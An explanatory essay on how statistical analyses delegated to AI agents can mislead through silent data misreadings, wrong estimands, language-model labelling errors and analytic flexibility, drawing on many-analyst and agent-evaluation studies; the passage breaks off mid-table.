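# How statistical analysis delegated to AI agents can mislead, and where expert judgement is still needed

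## What an AI agent does when it analyses data, and which steps need judgement

Statistical analysis uses data to answer a question with an estimate, such as the size of a difference or the strength of a relationship, and an indication of how uncertain that estimate is. For most of the history of computing, a person directed this work and software did the arithmetic, but AI agents now do both. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that plans a task, writes and runs code, reads the output and continues until it delivers a result. The user supplies a data file and a question and receives code, charts and a written conclusion.

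The arithmetic in such a report is often right, but the report can still mislead. Every analysis also contains interpretive steps, where the data alone do not settle what to do or conclude, so somebody has to make a judgement. For example, anyone can check a company's average customer satisfaction score by recalculating it, but this will not settle whether the average means much when half the customers never replied.

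### What earlier software automated

From around 1970, statistical packages such as SPSS and SAS took over the calculations, but their users still chose the rows, variables and test, typed the command, and interpreted the result. Automated machine learning (AutoML) also took over choosing the predictive model and tuning its settings, as Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) recount in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*.

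*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) describes an earlier analysis that sorted data science tasks by how open-ended they are and how much they depend on knowledge of the subject. Model building scores low on both, which is why it was automated first. A program can try a hundred models, score each on held-out data, and keep the best one, but there is no comparable score for deciding what should count as a "customer".

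Testini and colleagues distinguish an assistant, whose human user decides the sequence of steps, from an agent, which decides the sequence itself. An agent therefore makes the choices that the user of a statistical package used to make, and then writes the conclusion. Rahman and colleagues reviewed 45 data science agents in October 2025 and found that most concentrated on exploring data, drawing charts and building models, and neglected the first stage, working out what the question is. Agents have improved a great deal since then. But Testini and colleagues found that evaluations of agents mostly covered tasks with a fixed goal, such as building a model for a given target, and seldom covered open-ended ones. A high benchmark score may therefore be weak evidence of how well an agent handles the interpretive steps.

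### The agent's working loop

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a typical arrangement. Each agent started with a prompt that gave the location of a data file, a hypothesis in ordinary language and the quantity to estimate. It had three tools: a Python session that kept its state between commands, a command shell and a file editor. The language models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. Newer models have since superseded all four, but the agents' design is a general one.

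An AI agent analyses data in a loop. The model writes some brief reasoning and then code. The computer runs the code and returns the output, such as a table, a number or an error message. That output joins the conversation, the model reads it, and the cycle repeats. In the opening rounds the agent usually prints the column names, a few rows and some summaries, which provide most of the information it has about the data. Later rounds clean the file, fit a statistical model and perhaps try a variant. Bertran and colleagues stopped each run after 250 messages or an hour, and nobody intervened before then. The agent chose how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which variables to include and which statistical method to use. It then delivered its code, a narrative report and a verdict on whether the hypothesis was supported.

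An agent revises its work when its code crashes, or when the code runs but the result looks odd. After a crash, the error message often shows what is wrong. Deciding that a result looks odd, and what to change because of it, requires interpretation.

### One analysis from start to finish

Suppose that a user gives an agent a file of football records and asks whether referees give more red cards (which send a player off the pitch) to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The file is the one used in *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018). Its records came from a sports statistics company and cover 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, Germany, France and Spain, and the 3,147 referees those players had met in their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated each player's skin tone from a photograph, on a five-point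 scale.

| Step | What it involves in this file | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Load the data | Count 146,028 rows and list the columns | Computation |
| Establish what a row is | A row is one player paired with one referee, with all their matches together, so it may stand for one match or many | Interpretive: the documentation settles it, the numbers do not |
| Find the gaps | 468 players have no skin-tone rating | Computation |
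| Deal with the gaps | Players without a photograph tended to be newcomers, so dropping them changes whom the answer describes | Interpretive |
| Define "dark-skinned" | Average the two raters or pick one; keep the five-point scale or cut it in two, with the middle category on one side or the other | Interpretive |
| Choose the quantity to estimate | A difference or a ratio; among all players, or among players who are alike in other respects | Interpretive |
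| Choose what to adjust for | Position, height, age, league, club and more | Interpretive |
| Fit the model | Obtain the estimate and its uncertainty | Computation |
| State the conclusion | "Dark-skinned players receive more red cards", or "referees are biased" | Interpretive |

In some of the interpretive steps, an agent can make mistakes that don't produce an error message. The file lists each player's club and league when the company collected the data, which may not be where he was playing when he got the card. It also contains scores for racial bias, which an agent could easily take for the referees' own. According to CMU Statistics' *Bias in soccer refereeing*, a teaching guide to the data, the scores are averages from online tests taken by people in the referee's home country, not by the referees themselves.

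The **estimand** is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. For the question "Are referees harsher on dark-skinned players?", one possible estimand is the difference in the probability of a red card between dark- and light-skinned players, after adjustment for other variables. This is roughly the estimand that Bertran and colleagues gave their agents for this file.

An **effect size** expresses how large a difference or relationship is. In an invented example, light-skinned players receive 40 red cards in 10,000 appearances and dark-skinned players receive 52 in 10,000. The difference in risk is 12 cards per 10,000 appearances. Another common effect size, the odds ratio, divides the odds of a card in one group by the odds in the other. Here it is (52/9,948) ÷ (40/9,960), or about 1.30, where 1 would mean no difference. Both figures are correct, but "30% higher odds" sounds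 much more alarming than "12 more cards in 10,000 appearances".

A **confidence interval** is a range around the estimate that reflects sampling uncertainty. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, if the model's assumptions hold. For the invented counts, the interval runs from 0.86 to 1.97, which includes 1, the value that means no difference. With ten times as many appearances and the same rates, it would run from 1.14 to 1.48.

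The **p-value** is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and the model's other assumptions held. It is about 0.21 for the smaller invented dataset and below 0.001 for the larger one, although the odds ratio is 1.30 in both. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that a result is due to chance, and this error can appear even in specialists' articles. When the magazine *American Scientist* printed an edited version of an essay by the statistician Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken, a similar definition appeared in the second sentence. Gelman disowned it in *I didn't say that! Part 2* (2014).

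A **confounder** is a variable that distorts a comparison because it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) discusses a study that linked men's upper-body strength, measured by arm circumference, to their views on redistributing wealth. Many of the men were college students, and both arm size and political views plausibly change with age in those years. In the student samples, the overall link between arm size and opinion disappeared once the model included age.

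Finally, a **specification** is one complete set of analytic choices, covering data, variables, statistical model and type of test. The number of possible specifications multiplies with each added choice. Two ways of handling the missing ratings, three ways of coding skin tone, four statistical models and five optional variables give 2 × 3 × 4 × 2⁵ = 768 specifications. An agent's report typically presents one or a few of them.

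### Human experts disagree on the same data

Results already depended on the analyst before AI agents were used. Silberzahn and colleagues built the red-card file to find out how much. They gave the same data and question to 29 teams, a design known as a many-analyst study. The teams had 61 analysts in total, 38 of whom held a doctorate. Each team first worked alone, then commented on other teams' methods without seeing their results, and could revise its analysis before submitting a final version.

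Twenty teams found a statistically significant link between darker skin and more red cards, and nine did not. The odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Every team used the number of matches. Beyond that, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of variables, and three teams adjusted for nothing else.

The estimates are closer together than their range suggests, with 24 of the 29 between 1.02 and 1.48. The two largest, 2.88 and 2.93, are extremely imprecise (the interval around 2.93 runs from 0.11 to 78.66). The teams disagreed more about whether the effect was statistically significant than about its size, so their verdicts alone give a poor idea of what they found. Two teams estimated an odds ratio of 1.28, but one had an interval of 1.04 to 1.57 and the other 0.77 to 2.13, so only the first team's result was significant. A third team's estimate of 1.03 was also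 significant, while the estimate of 2.93 was not.

Silberzahn and colleagues found little sign that weaker analysts had caused the disagreement. Among the nine teams with the most statistical expertise, 78% reported a significant effect, compared with 68% of the rest, and the estimates were about equally scattered in both groups. Analyses that other teams rated highly had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for those with lower ratings. Team leaders' prior beliefs did not predict their results either. With only 29 teams, these comparisons could easily miss a moderate influence, but they are unlikely to miss one strong enough to explain the whole spread.

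The last row of the table above also caused problems. As Silberzahn and colleagues state, the data can show an association between skin tone and red cards but cannot establish why it exists. In a closing survey, 78% of the analysts agreed that the effect was positive and its mechanism unknown. On average, they rated the statement that referee bias was the likely cause at only 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 7. Bertran and colleagues, who later gave the same file to AI agents and got similarly conflicting verdicts, were less careful when they summarised the human result as 20 teams having found "significant evidence of bias".

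Breznau, Rinke and colleagues published a larger study four years later, *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022). They asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. The teams received survey data from 31 countries, collected in up to five waves between 1985 and 2016. They had to submit a plan before running their models. Members of every team that finished became co-authors whatever they found, which removed the usual incentive to produce a striking result.

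The teams that reported numbers submitted 1,253 models. Slightly more than half of the estimates were not significantly different from zero, a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 16.9% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, which made 89 conclusions in all. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis, 23 supported it, and 12 were that it could not be tested with these data. Breznau and colleagues then coded 107 recurring features of the analyses and the analysts and tried to predict the results from them, but 95.2% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. They also found that the share of a team's own tests that backed its conclusion accounted for only about a third of the differences in conclusions, so researchers with similar results still drew different conclusions.

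This is less alarming if the teams were answering different questions, as Engzell (2023) argues in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*. In his view, the teams tested several hypotheses, because they had several measures of immigration and six of support for policies ranging from jobs to housing, and it would have been remarkable if their results had agreed. He adds that much of the variation lies within teams and that most estimates fall in a narrow band around zero, much like those in the published study the teams started from. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answer that they wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it, rather than find the best test of the hypothesis. Engzell seems right that the hypothesis was vague, but the problem remains for people who delegate an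 analysis, because most users give an agent just a file and a loosely worded question.

Both studies might also have picked unusually contentious material. The best evidence on whether they did comes from *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite. This is more agreement than the immigration study found. But all the analysts upheld the original claim in only 34 of the 100 cases, and they had seen the original papers, which may have pulled them towards agreement.

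### The garden of forking paths

In the many-analyst studies the disagreement is visible because many teams did the work. Ordinarily there is one analyst and one result, and Gelman and Loken explain why that result can mislead even when the analyst is honest and runs a single test. Write *y* for the data, *T* for the test, and φ for the whole bundle of choices about which cases to exclude, how to code the variables and which comparison to make. They distinguish four procedures:

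- *T*(*y*): there is only one possible test, and the researcher runs it.
- *T*(*y*; φ): many tests are possible, and the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
- *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)): the researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
- *T*(*y*; φⱼ) for *j* = 1, …, *J*: the researcher runs many tests and reports the best. This is fishing, or p-hacking.

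Researchers who face criticism usually reply that they did not fish for significant results. Gelman and Loken believe them, but argue that the choice of analysis, φ(*y*), usually depends on the data, and that this undermines the p-value just as fishing does.

They imagine an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans solve a short mathematics problem about either health care or the military. The theory is that context matters, with Democrats doing better on health care and Republicans on the military. The researcher can explain a pattern found only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one found only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context. Either explanation fits the theory, and the researcher runs just one test, on the group where the pattern appeared. But a 5% threshold is meant to give a 5% false-alarm rate for the whole procedure when there is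 no real effect, and the procedure here includes the choice of group. If there are two separate groups and the researcher always tests the more promising one, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. With ten such options, it would be about 40%.

Choices that affect the result arise in data processing as well as in statistical analysis. In *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, Gelman (2018) sees little difference between the two, since deciding which rows to discard opens as many paths through the analysis as deciding which test to run. Gelman and Loken consider it reasonable for scientists to refine their hypotheses as they look at the data. They expect this to do little harm when real differences are large and measurements are precise, but it is risky when effects are small and data are noisy.

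Silberzahn and colleagues distinguish disagreement between analysts from "forking paths", where analysis choices depend on the data, although several authors use the term for any disagreement between analysts. The distinction matters because preregistration, which means filing the analysis plan before seeing the data, stops choices from depending on the data but would not have made the 29 teams agree, since each would have registered a different plan.

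An AI agent is exposed to both. It works by looking at output and deciding what to do next, so unless the user fixes the plan beforehand, its choice of analysis normally depends on the data, as in φ(*y*). An agent that prints red cards by league, notices that one league looks strange and drops it has based its specification on the data, even if its report shows a single regression. Bertran and colleagues point to theoretical work showing that repeated rounds of this kind can fit an analysis to the quirks of one dataset even when each step looks sound. Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because anyone can give an agent altered data, run it again and see which path it takes, while we can only guess what a human analyst would have done with different data.

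## Deciding what the data mean and what to measure

Before an agent can test anything, it has to work out what the columns, codes and rows in a file stand for, and which of them measures what the user asked about. Mistakes at this stage seldom stop the code. *Fail Loudly* (2026), a paper on checking agents' analyses while they run, calls them silent errors, meaning that the output looks plausible but is wrong and nothing signals a failure. For example, a user might ask how many customers cancelled last year. The agent prints a few rows, guesses that the status column contains the word "cancelled", and counts the matching rows. If the company records cancellations as "closed", the agent reports zero. Listing every distinct value in the column would show that "cancelled" never appears, which a preview of a few rows cannot establish.

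A count of zero would probably make somebody suspicious, but most of these errors produce ordinary-looking numbers. Statistics calculated from those numbers don't reveal the error either, since a confidence interval would be just as narrow if the column measured something other than what the analyst assumed.

### Missing-value codes and undocumented choices

Survey files often store "no answer" as a number. In the 1996 wave of the International Social Survey Programme, for example, the household income variable uses 999,996. In an invented sample of 1,000 people, suppose ten refused to give their income and the other 990 earn 30,000 on average. If an agent reads the code as an income, the average rises to about 39,700, almost a third too high. A chart of the incomes would make this mistake obvious, but smaller codes are harder to spot.

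*Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested models that researchers can run on their own computers, which matters when survey data are confidential. The weakest model, Ministral 3 14B, coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. Removing the negative codes would then have left these people in the analysis with an income code of 1. The scripts ran without warnings and the variables looked well-formed, so only a cell-by-cell comparison with correctly prepared data revealed the problem. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, produced data that gave the same coefficients as the correct data in all six regressions.

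The right answer was known in these tests, but often the documentation doesn't say how the original analysts prepared the data, and the agent has to guess. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, measured how much this matters as part of a larger experiment on how agents reach conclusions. They asked two agents to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy, the same study that Breznau and colleagues' 73 teams had started from. The agents were Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both since superseded. They tested five levels of information, from little more than the data and the research question to the full paper and its code.

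Given only a description of the methods, Claude Code matched the sign and significance of 68.6% of the published coefficients, and Codex matched 77.8%. Both figures exceeded 91% when the agents were also given the exact model. Exact agreement on the odds ratio, test statistic and significance marker was much rarer. Even with the model and results described, Claude Code averaged below 1% and Codex reached 39.4%. When given the original code, the agents reproduced everything except one significance marker, which was wrong in the published table.

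Alizadeh and colleagues traced much of the gap to four choices that appeared in neither the paper nor its supplement:

- what to do with people whose income was coded 999,996;
- what to enter under self-employment for people outside the labour force;
- how to fit the education codes, which differed between the survey's waves, into three categories;
- which country to leave out as the baseline in the regression.

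Different runs settled these questions differently, and the number of respondents in the analysis shifted by up to about 1,000 per outcome.

Alizadeh and colleagues blame the original documentation more than the agents, which seems fair, since a careful person with the same materials would also have had to guess. The guesses also seldom changed the sign or significance of a result, which is reassuring. But a guess in an agent's script looks just like a documented rule, so a user who runs the agent once has no hint that another run would have kept a different set of people.

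### Misreading what the data describe

Agents sometimes get the answer wrong even when the documentation contains it. The most detailed record of this is *Neurodata Without Boredom* (Zhang and Branson, 2026), which tested agents on eight published datasets of brain activity in mice. The agents had to convert each dataset into a common format so that a simple model could infer what the mouse was doing from its neural activity. For each dataset, they received the raw data, the accompanying paper and the original analysis code. They also received unusually thorough instructions to keep notes, compare the data with the paper, and try a small sample before converting everything.

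Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each attempted every dataset three times, for 48 runs in total. Every run finished and produced data in the required format. Two human evaluators then rated 1,236 separate decisions, using reference solutions that Zhang and Branson had written. One evaluator judged 159 of the decisions, about 13%, to be wrong or of concern. When the ratings were reduced to acceptable or not, the two evaluators agreed on 90% of decisions.

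This is a good score for individual decisions, but an analysis needs all of them to be right. The evaluators rated about 26 decisions per run. If each had an independent 95% chance of being right, all 26 would be right only about a quarter of the time (0.95²⁶ ≈ 0.26). In the experiment, 11 of the 48 runs passed every automatic check against the reference solution. Zhang and Branson later tried Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 with improved instructions. The average quality of decisions rose, to 91% for Opus 5 as scored by AI judges that had the reference solutions, but again 11 of 48 runs passed every check. This count is only a rough guide, because the checks failed some defensible choices and passed some bad ones. Newer models have also come out since these tests.

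Few of the failures were programming errors. Most were mistakes about what the data meant or how to process them, as in these cases:

- **A reversed code.** One dataset recorded a mouse's choice as +1 for left and −1 for right. All three Claude Code runs assumed the opposite, and one even wrote the wrong assumption into a comment in its code. All three Codex runs found the convention in the source code of the data provider's software.
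- **A misleading name.** A variable called `bp.R` looked like a record of the mouse licking to the right. It actually recorded that right was the correct answer in that trial. Four of six runs used it as the mouse's behaviour, although other variables in the file would have revealed the difference.
- **An unjustified filter.** In a dataset with about 4.1 million neurons, the agents should have kept all of them. The three Codex runs applied three different filters and kept 7.4%, 8.7% and 2.5%. One run excluded the primary visual area from a study of vision.
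- **The wrong unit.** Some recordings captured several layers of the brain at once, and the data provider stored each layer in its own file. All six runs treated each file as a separate session. Every agent had described the distinction correctly in its own notes and then ignored it in its code.

Performance scores are an unreliable way to detect such mistakes. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout a dataset does not change the accuracy of a model that predicts them. In another case, a Claude Code run averaged brain activity over 750-millisecond intervals, which removed much of the detail that made the data useful. The predictive model then scored higher than it did on the reference data, because the averaging had made the task easier.

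Repeating the run exposes only some of these errors. The three Codex filters disagreed, so a user who compared the runs would have noticed a problem. But all three Claude Code runs reversed left and right, and all six runs mistook files for sessions. Runs may therefore agree only because they share an assumption.

Agents do better at finding data than these examples might suggest. In tests with questions about databases, *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) found that agents generally chose the right tables and columns, and mostly failed in planning or carrying out the calculation. This fits the neuroscience results fairly well, since the agents that misread `bp.R` had found a relevant column but calculated with it without checking what it recorded.

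*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in Earth science. In one test, an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. Some cells on the map were part land and part sea, so the calculation had to weight each cell by its share of land. The agent left out the weighting, although it had access to the necessary description of the data. Its chart was within a few per cent of the correct values, close enough to pass a visual check.

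In one analysis, an AI agent subtracted a reconstruction of past weather from a climate model's projection of the future and presented the difference as climate change. Both datasets were sound, but every climate model runs somewhat warm or cold compared with the real world, and this subtraction counts that bias as part of the change. The usual method is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past, which has roughly the same bias. This method was not documented in the files, and a reviewer caught the mistake.

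One remedy is to take such decisions away from the agent. In the river-basin test, language models that could use only a set of validated tools solved 82% of tasks at the first attempt, compared with about 5% when they wrote their own code. There were only seven tasks, all in hydrology, and experts first had to build the right choices into the tools, so the gain shows how much expert knowledge helped in this setting. Working code serves a similar purpose. It solved the reproduction problem for Alizadeh and colleagues' agents, and Zhang and Branson recommend that anyone who shares data include it, along with clear variable names.

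### Measuring the wrong outcome

Even when an agent reads every column correctly, it may choose one that does not measure what the user cares about. People have made this mistake, with serious consequences. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that was meant to select patients with the greatest health needs for extra medical support, but predicted health costs instead. Costs depend on access to care as well as illness, so Black patients, who had less access, cost less than equally sick white patients.

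The algorithm's cost predictions appeared accurate for both groups, but at the same risk score Black patients were considerably sicker, as Zhang and Coston recount in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026). *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that removing the disparity would have raised the proportion of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out, and may not hold elsewhere. In any setting, however, testing how well a model predicts costs cannot show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

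Zhang and Coston studied a related mistake that can arise when the recorded outcome depends on an earlier decision. Staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate, and they want to know how likely a child is to be reported again if nobody intervenes. But the agency's records include many families that were investigated and received help, which may have prevented a second report.

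In an invented example, 40% of type A families are reported again if they get no help, and 10% if they do. Half of them get help, so their recorded rate is 25%. For type B families, the rate is 30% with or without help. A model trained on all the records therefore ranks type B as higher risk, although type A families are at greater risk without help and are the only ones who benefit from it.

Let *X* be what the agency knows about a case, *T* = 1 if it intervened and 0 if it did not, and *Y* the recorded outcome. The agency wants E[*Y*(0) | *X*], the expected outcome without intervention. A model trained on all the records estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the expected outcome under past practice. The simplest fix is to train only on cases where nobody intervened, which gives E[*Y* | *X*, *T* = 0]. This equals E[*Y*(0) | *X*] only if, among cases with the same *X*, the decision to intervene was unrelated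 to how the case would have turned out without intervention. Every value of *X* must also include some cases without intervention. The fix fails if staff reacted to something that is not in the file, such as the tone of a caller's voice.

Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic this task and two like it. The other two were to predict what patients' costs would be without a special care programme and what jobseekers would earn without training. Each prompt described the problem and the columns, and included ten rows of data. The models replied once, with code and an explanation, so the study tested how they set up the problem, not a full agent run. Seven versions of the prompt gave different amounts of guidance, and the models produced 9,240 responses in all. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested, scored them. In a check on the newer models' responses, its judgement of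 the code agreed with an author's in 104 of 105 cases.

The table shows how often the code estimated the right quantity. The older group of six models, tested in August 2026, included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The newer group of five, tested in September, included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. "With context" means the prompt also explained, in ordinary language, how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions.

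| Task | Older models, no guidance | Newer models, no guidance | Older models, with context | Newer models, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% | 51% | 100% |
| Health care | 0% | 2% | 57% | 99% |
| Employment | 20% | 78% | 51% | 99% |

When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, both groups scored 99–100%. The models could therefore write the right code, but without guidance they often did not choose the method the problem called for. The newer models needed only a plain description of the situation. Their high score on the employment task may partly reflect familiarity, because the data come from a job-training study that researchers have analysed for decades.

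Without guidance, 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but included code that ignored this. In 63 of these 86 responses, the text warned that the predictions did not show what would happen without intervention. This warning doesn't help users who look only at the risk scores or don't understand what it implies. Only 1.1% of the newer models' responses without guidance falsely claimed to have estimated the right quantity.

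When Zhang and Coston told the models to train only on cases without intervention, nearly all of them did. But among the responses with correct code, only 2.4% from the older models and 21.1% from the newer ones named any assumption behind the method. One such assumption is that staff did not act on information outside the file, and someone who knows the hotline has to judge whether that is true.

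Zhang and Coston did not test whether models notice a poor stand-in such as cost. Their own health-care task used cost as the outcome, so a response could score full marks and still repeat the error that Obermeyer and colleagues found. The child-welfare and health-care records were also synthetic, and real ones could produce different results.

### When a language model labels the text

Some things people want to measure are recorded only as text. To find out whether complaints are increasing, someone first has to decide which customer messages are complaints. Agents can do this by searching for patterns of words, the method most agents in *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* used, or by asking a language model to label each message. The labels then become a column in the data, and the analysis usually assumes they are correct.

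Every method of labelling makes two kinds of error. **Sensitivity** is the proportion of real complaints that the model labels as complaints. **Specificity** is the proportion of other messages that it correctly leaves out. The rate of complaints in the labelled data is then

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term counts the real complaints that the model catches, and the second counts its false alarms.

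Suppose that in two regions exactly 20% of messages are complaints, and that sensitivity is 0.8 in both. Customers in the second region write more bluntly, so the model raises more false alarms there. Specificity is 0.95 in the first region and 0.85 in the second. The observed rates are:

- first region: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 20%
- second region: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.16 + 0.12 = 28%

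The model's labelling errors have created a difference of eight percentage points where none exists. In the first region, its missed complaints and false alarms happen to cancel out. With 1,000 messages from each region, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 12 points, and the p-value is about 0.00003. With 100 messages from each, the p-value would be about 0.19. Collecting more data makes the false result more convincing because it reduces the sampling error but not the labelling error.

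Errors do less damage when they are equally common in both groups. The observed difference is then the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the factor is 0.75, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5, which is too small but in the right direction.

The same problem arises when a model gives scores instead of yes-or-no labels. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in which the model scores one group too high by δ/2 and the other too low by δ/2. The errors average to zero, so the overall mean is correct, but the difference between the groups is wrong by δ.

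Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, showed by simulation that a more accurate labeller can lead to a worse estimate. Their simulated study searched medical notes for side effects of a new drug, whose true effect was a logistic regression coefficient of 1.0 (an odds ratio of about 2.7). A labeller that was right 85% of the time and made random errors led to an estimate of 0.62. A second labeller was right 93.6% of the time, but it missed side effects mostly in patients who had taken the new drug, and the estimate fell to 0.37. A third was right 93.8% of the time but missed them mostly in the other patients, which led to an estimate of 1.43.

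They then replaced the human labels in two published studies with labels from eight language models. The first study was a trial of a reading programme in 30 American primary schools, where trained graders' scores of children's essays gave an effect size of 0.44. Scores from all eight models also showed a significant benefit, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The model whose scores correlated best with the human graders' did not give the estimate closest to the original. The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. The original result was that it does, but labels from two of the eight models reversed this.

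It is less clear who was right about Russian television. Crowd workers produced the original labels, and deciding whether a news item implicitly credits an official requires interpretation. The models may have applied a different definition. But a user who gets an answer from one model cannot know that another would have given the opposite answer.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest estimate so far of how common such errors are. The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left- or right-wing. Eighteen models, from very small ones up to GPT-4o, produced 13 million labels. For each of 2,361 hypotheses about a difference between two groups of texts, the researchers ran one regression with the human labels and another with a model's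 labels, then checked whether the conclusions matched.

The models' labels led to a wrong conclusion in 31% to 50% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 53% for completely random labels. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, 31%. Its labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. The 31% rate gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it would change if one kind were more common.

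These numbers depend partly on how a wrong conclusion was defined and which hypotheses were tested. A conclusion counted as wrong if the significance or direction of the result changed. When a p-value is close to 0.05, changing a few labels can change the significance without much effect on the estimate, and errors were most common near that threshold. About half of the hypotheses compared texts with and without a certain keyword, which a researcher might not have chosen to study. But errors also occurred far from the threshold, and the effect sizes were unreliable too. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was off by 40% on average. In some tasks, more than half of the conclusions were wrong even though label accuracy scores were above 0.93.

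Careful prompting barely reduced errors, and the style of the prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in them. Small changes in wording could still alter individual results. By choosing among the models and five to seven prompts per task, a dishonest analyst could produce a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. An agent that labels text as part of a longer analysis also has to choose a model and a prompt, and the user may never see either.

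All the models in these two studies are now well behind the best available. Newer ones probably label more accurately, and better models did make fewer errors in Baumann and colleagues' results. But Yang and Wang's simulation shows that accuracy alone is not enough, because it also matters whether the errors are equally common in the groups being compared.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of the texts in each group to estimate the error rates. If those rates were known exactly, rearranging the formula would give the true rate, which in the second region is (0.28 − 0.15) ÷ (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.20. Because they are estimated from a sample, the corrected rate is uncertain too.

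Baumann and colleagues tested 21 combinations of remedies, with between 25 and 1,000 human labels:

- **Replacing some model labels with human ones** did little. False positives remained at 30–38%, because most of the labels still came from the model.
- **Discarding the model's labels and analysing only the human ones** worked surprisingly well. With 100 human labels, the false-positive rate was about 10%. With 1,000, the overall error rate was about 20%, the lowest of any method.
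- **Statistical correction** uses the human sample to estimate the model's errors and adjusts the result for them. One such method, confidence-driven inference, brought false positives down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But corrected analyses missed many more real differences, by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing the labels.
- **Choosing the model that best matched the human labels** lowered the overall error rate by about four percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

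Yang and Wang recommend correction with human labels as well, and repeating the analysis with several models, but they tested neither.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) is more optimistic about correction. It recommends combining several sets of model labels and having experts label 5–10% of the texts, which it describes as enough to remove the bias and make the estimate more precise. The number of human labels matters more than their share of the total, so part of the disagreement may come from stating the recommendation as a percentage. Five per cent of 40,000 texts is 2,000 human labels, twice the most that Baumann and colleagues tried, whereas 5% of 1,000 texts is only 50.

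The source of the labels also matters. In the example of the two regions, the model labels about 88% of messages correctly overall, which sounds acceptable but does not show that the difference between the regions is false. If people labelled 100 messages from each region, they would find that about 80 in each were not complaints. The model would have wrongly labelled about 4 of these as complaints in the first region and 12 in the second.

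## Choosing variables and models: why the same data give different answers

Even an agent that understands the data usually has several reasonable specifications to choose from. This freedom, called analytic flexibility, becomes a problem when the specifications give different answers and the user sees only one.

### How seven decisions become 1,440 specifications

*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports a many-analyst study in which 164 research teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same data. The data were records of 720 million trades in EURO STOXX 50 futures, which are contracts tied to an index of large European companies. One hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed over time. In an efficient market, prices follow a random walk, meaning that past price movements don't help to predict future ones.

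Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, list the main decisions that a test of this hypothesis involves:

| Decision | Common options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the opening and closing periods of each day? | Yes, no | 2 |
| Exclude certain days, such as those in settlement weeks? | Yes, no | 2 |
| What to do with extreme values | Keep them, drop them, or pull them in to a limit | 3 |
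| How often to calculate the measure | Daily, weekly, monthly, yearly | 4 |
| How to estimate change over time | Fit a straight line, average the percentage changes, or average the changes in logarithms | 3 |
| How to measure efficiency | Autocorrelation, variance ratio | 2 |
| Which time intervals to use in that measure | Five choices, such as daily against monthly | 5 |

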